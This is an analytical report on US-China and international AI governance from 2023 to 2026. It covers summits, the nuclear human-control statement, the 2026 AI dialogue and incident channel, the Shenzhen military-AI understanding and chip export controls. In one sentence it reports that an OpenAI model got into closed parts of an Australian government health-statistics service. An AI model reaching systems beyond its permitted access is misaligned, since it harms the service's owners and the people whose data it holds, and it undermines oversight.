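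The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who will report on AI every year without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both may deal only with non-military AI. A panel that the United States and China both trusted could narrow their disagreement about how fast AI is advancing, and so about how far power is likely to shift. But the United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

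National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. They have tested models together and compared their methods, which is useful preparation for any agreement that depends on measuring what a model can do. But China is not a member, and in 2025 the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names and gave more weight to national security.

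The AI summits have produced only declarations, which bind nobody:

- **Bletchley Park, November 2023.** The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.
- **Seoul, May 2024.** Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk. China attended but did not sign.
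- **Paris, February 2025.** About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** The United States, China and Britain all endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI.

The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A year later the United States could sign in New Delhi without conceding much, because by then the summits had largely turned from the dangers of AI to its uses.

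Support for rules on military AI has shrunk. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed a general call for responsible military use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more practical "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, since governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

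### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold them when they met in California six months earlier. The American delegation consisted largely of technology and security officials, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions, especially on the sale of advanced chips.

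There was no second meeting. The two sides had come to discuss different problems, and they had not set up a secretariat or a schedule that obliged them to meet again. An American election was also six months away, and in January 2025 a new administration replaced the officials who had run the talks.

The two governments nevertheless reached a more specific agreement that November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States could accept it easily because keeping a human in control had been American policy since at least 2022. Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence act the following month. There is no sign that China had planned to let a machine make the decision either.

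The blueprint that China had declined to endorse in Seoul two months earlier also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, which covered much else. But Xi accepted the principle when the agreement contained little else and he could agree to it directly with an American president.

The Lima statement has no inspectors, and rules for inspection would be very hard to write because each side would have to look inside the other's nuclear command system, the last thing either would show a rival. The statement also leaves a large gap, since a president could comply with it and still personally order the use of nuclear weapons because of a false warning from an AI system.

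### The Beijing agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The announcement included no agenda or date for the talks.

The timing was due in good part to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed Chinese officials. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying access to Chinese users. Later, she says, it began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed.

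The two governments shared only part of this fear. Criminals with such a model, or an AI system that got out of control, could harm both, and they can work together against those dangers. But China also feared what the United States might do with Mythos, and a warning channel for accidents does little about that. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, suggests considering China's inclusion in efforts to use such models to protect critical infrastructure, which might help more.

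The agreement also came amid open hostility over technology. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

By July the governments had released few details of the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing. She supported talks as a way to see where Chinese AI was going, and asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it would also confirm the suspicions of Chinese security officials, who could reasonably decide to tell the Americans as little as possible. The trade-off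 between transparency and security evidently arises even in talks, well before anyone proposes an inspection.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

The first exchange took place that September, during trade negotiations in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, officials discussed AI in the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents.

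Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, which comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese wording is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two are close but not identical:

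| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| **Whether the talks exist yet** | The countries "established" them | The countries "agree on the establishment" of them |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The disagreement is probably harmless because neither government seems to mean anything narrower by its term, though it would matter if they ever had to decide which systems a rule covered.

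The Chinese list of outcomes also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing and handling crises. This memorandum might matter as much as the AI channel, because a warning about a misbehaving AI system could be urgent for military commanders. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs in the visit as a whole, but cites analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

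According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Xi was also politely objecting to American restrictions on chips. A few days later the ministry said that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and would talk to Washington alongside it (reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so direct dialogue is one of the few forms of regular contact on the subject that both governments accept.

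### Whether the dialogue and channel are working

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of Washington's aims for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

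A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced a date for the promised session. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had expected that meeting to advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the promised session. Neither China's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned a separate session of officials, and it is unclear whether one took place before the end of the month.

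The trade talks moved faster. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was about to start a working group on agriculture. Agriculture is an easier subject than AI, and George Chen, a consultant she quotes, thinks the governments may want to begin with easy subjects and build trust from there.

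The governments have not said publicly who staffs the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

An example shows how much the criteria matter. Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing's first guess is that there is a 30 per cent chance Washington did it on purpose. Suppose also that Washington would report one deliberate attack in five as an accident, to cover it up. What Beijing should then believe depends on how reliably Washington reports real accidents:

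| Washington reports | Chance of a deliberate attack if it sends a warning | Chance if it sends none |
|---|---|---|
| 9 accidents in 10 | 9% | 77% |
| 3 accidents in 10 | 22% | 33% |

If the thresholds are vague and Washington reports few accidents, the channel hardly changes Beijing's estimate. If the thresholds are clear, a warning is very reassuring, but silence becomes alarming. A government that promised to report nearly everything would need to learn of accidents quickly, and it depends on private companies for that information. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into closed parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, and the news broke only in September. If the service had been Chinese and Washington had sent no warning all summer, having a well-designed channel could have made matters worse.

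That case also involved a third country, and neither government has published anything that settles whether the United States would have had to tell China about it. A duty to report only incidents that affect the other country would be easier to keep, but it would give less warning of a dangerous model that had so far caused harm only elsewhere.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced the latest agreement on American television on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should start unless a human is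 involved.

A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule covering only major operations would let thousands of drones do so once an officer has launched the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi required over nuclear weapons, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

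China's account of the meeting does not make clear which rule Xi accepted, if either. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that he wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's statement, but it is a general hope about AI and does not mention military decisions. After Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same commitment. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

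The Shenzhen understanding may still be worth having. If two armed forces rely on fast automated systems, they could start fighting before anyone in either capital knows what has happened, and a pause for human judgement would make that less likely. But the understanding does not rule out a preventive attack, because a president could study the matter for months, order missiles fired at a rival's data centres, and still comply with it.

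### Chip restrictions as an obstacle and a lever

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, they now also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said in an interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

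The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to limit exports of the machines that make them. Supporters argue that the controls keep the most powerful AI away from a hostile government and give the leading country more time to be careful. But a longer American lead also means a larger shift in power if AI proves decisive. Chinese officials see the controls as strong evidence of American aims, because a country that only wanted to be safe from accidents would not obviously need them.

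US restrictions on chip sales to China have already hindered agreement once, in Geneva. But China lacks computing power, so Washington could offer to sell it more chips in return for inspections or limits on training. Chips sold openly to declared sites would also be easier to count than smuggled ones.

Recent experience with Nvidia's H200 suggests that offering to sell chips gives a state little leverage if the buyer suspects it will later cut off the supply. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but it is the best one China may buy. Washington approved sales, but China held up the purchases, and in November Bessent was still complaining of a "paucity of orders". In the DigiChina forum, Lee explains that Chinese AI companies wanted the chips while security officials feared depending on the United States. Aidan Powers-Riggs, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that Nvidia's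 supply chain runs through Taiwan, so each purchase would remind Beijing how much it depends on an island it claims.

China can also apply pressure through rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. In the trade war of 2025, the United States and China each found that it could hurt the other badly, and that October they agreed to a truce. Triolo thinks both have overused this kind of pressure and that escalating to force a settlement has become "a dead end". But mutual vulnerability did produce a bargain, though it concerned minerals, chips and tariffs, not AI. Chips do not appear in China's list of the September outcomes, so the two governments at least did not announce any exchange of chips for restraint in AI.

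The chip measures of 16 November did not stop the Shenzhen meeting or the understanding that Bessent described. He said, correctly, that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it survived. An agreement that required either side to give up some of its AI programme would limit that side's ability to compete, and could hardly go unaffected by a week of new chip restrictions.

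### Which conditions mattered

Diplomats and researchers have proposed various conditions for success in such negotiations. The ratings here are rough judgements, and "parity" refers to AI:

| Condition | Bletchley, 2023 | Geneva talks, 2024 | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Dialogue and channel, 2026 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A danger both fear** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
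| **Low cost to the race** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Narrow subject** | No | No | Yes | Channel only | Partly |
| **Checkable** | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| **Leaders' personal backing** | Partly | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the American account |
| **Standing institution** | Partly | No | No | Promised | No |
| **Rough parity** | No | No | No | Nearly | Nearly |
| **Support at home** | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Divided | Unclear |
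| **Insulated from trade and Taiwan** | Mostly | No | Mostly | No | Partly |
| **How it fared** | Led to a scientific report and safety institutes; later summits moved away from danger | One meeting | Still stands, with no way to check it | One exchange held; November session unconfirmed; no public thresholds | Unexplained |

The only condition that every agreement met is that it required states to give up little. No more demanding agreement exists for comparison, so the table cannot prove that one would fail. But governments had plenty of chances to propose one and chose less demanding agreements instead, which is some evidence that it would. Requiring little is also not enough to secure agreement, since both powers refused the principles at A Coruña even though they were not legally binding.

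A shared danger seems to get talks started. The Geneva talks struggled partly because the two delegations feared different things, while Mythos gave both governments a reason to talk in 2026. Public alarm grew again that September. ChinaTechNews reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then all called for tighter regulation.

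Alarm about AI can also divide the two sides. Trump at first dismissed the existential warnings as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Beijing thought Amodei's warnings were meant to help the United States. Their suspicion of talk about slowing down eased enough for the September agreement, but it would return quickly if anyone proposed a real limit.

The leaders' personal backing helps explain how quickly agreements came in 2026. Trump and Xi had met three times by November, and the summits forced bureaucracies to prepare when they might otherwise have delayed. But this support may not last. Ng quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump cannot promise anything about his successor. The talks that Biden and Xi ordered in 2023 stopped after one meeting, even though both leaders were still in office.

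A standing institution might sustain an agreement through such gaps, as annual meetings did for the Soviet and American navies. The AI dialogue could do the same if it had a fixed schedule and permanent staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Officials would then have work to do at each meeting, however well the presidents were getting along.

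In 2024 American companies had a clear lead, and Washington had little to gain from rules that would also bind them. By 2026 Chinese models were close behind, which gave Washington more reason to talk to China. But Mythos and Trump's enthusiasm for summits arrived in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from parity.

Support at home looks fragile in both countries. Triolo thought in May that the thaw would last only if both presidents restrained their own hardliners. By November this had become harder in Washington, where chip sales to China had come under fresh suspicion. Trump's party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections. Ng reports the view that a farm deal with China might help it recover, but no one has suggested that an AI agreement would win many votes.

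Neither the Geneva talks nor the 2026 dialogue was protected from other disputes, and quarrels over Taiwan have interrupted talks on other subjects. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi and Trump discussed AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, and Xi raised Taiwan in the same conversations.

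Including AI in the trade talks gave it experienced negotiators and a powerful patron in Bessent, and meant that the AI dialogue could progress while trade relations were improving. But if trade relations break down, the AI dialogue may end too. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses and officials still meet on AI in the spring, the dialogue will have survived a breakdown in trade relations, which the Geneva talks never had to do.

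### Whether any agreement has limited AI development

No agreement between governments has yet capped the size of a training run, banned a kind of AI research or required a state to stop building a more capable model. The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding cover how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel is for use after something goes wrong. A government could keep every promise made in Lima, Washington and Shenzhen and still develop AI as fast as it can.

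The EU's AI Act is binding law in 27 countries. Since August 2025 it has required companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks. But it does not limit how capable a model can be, it exempts military systems, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are outside the EU.

States have cooperated to slow AI development in one important case, when the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict China's supply of chip-making equipment. So governments can coordinate on hardware and accept some commercial losses, as they did when Dutch and Japanese companies gave up sales in a large market. But the three states limited a rival's programme, not their own. No government has accepted such a limit on itself in return for a rival doing the same.

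AI companies could also agree on shared limits. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to keep to limits that each would set for itself. They might instead choose, for instance, a level of capability that none would pass until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

A foreign government would have little reason to rely on such a pact among firms. A company can withdraw, a rival that has not signed can overtake it, and a government that wants a more powerful model can order one. According to ChinaTechNews, Amodei has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the United States and China. Still, the pact would state a level of capability at which a company would have to stop and prove that it was safe to continue, which the two governments' agreements do not.
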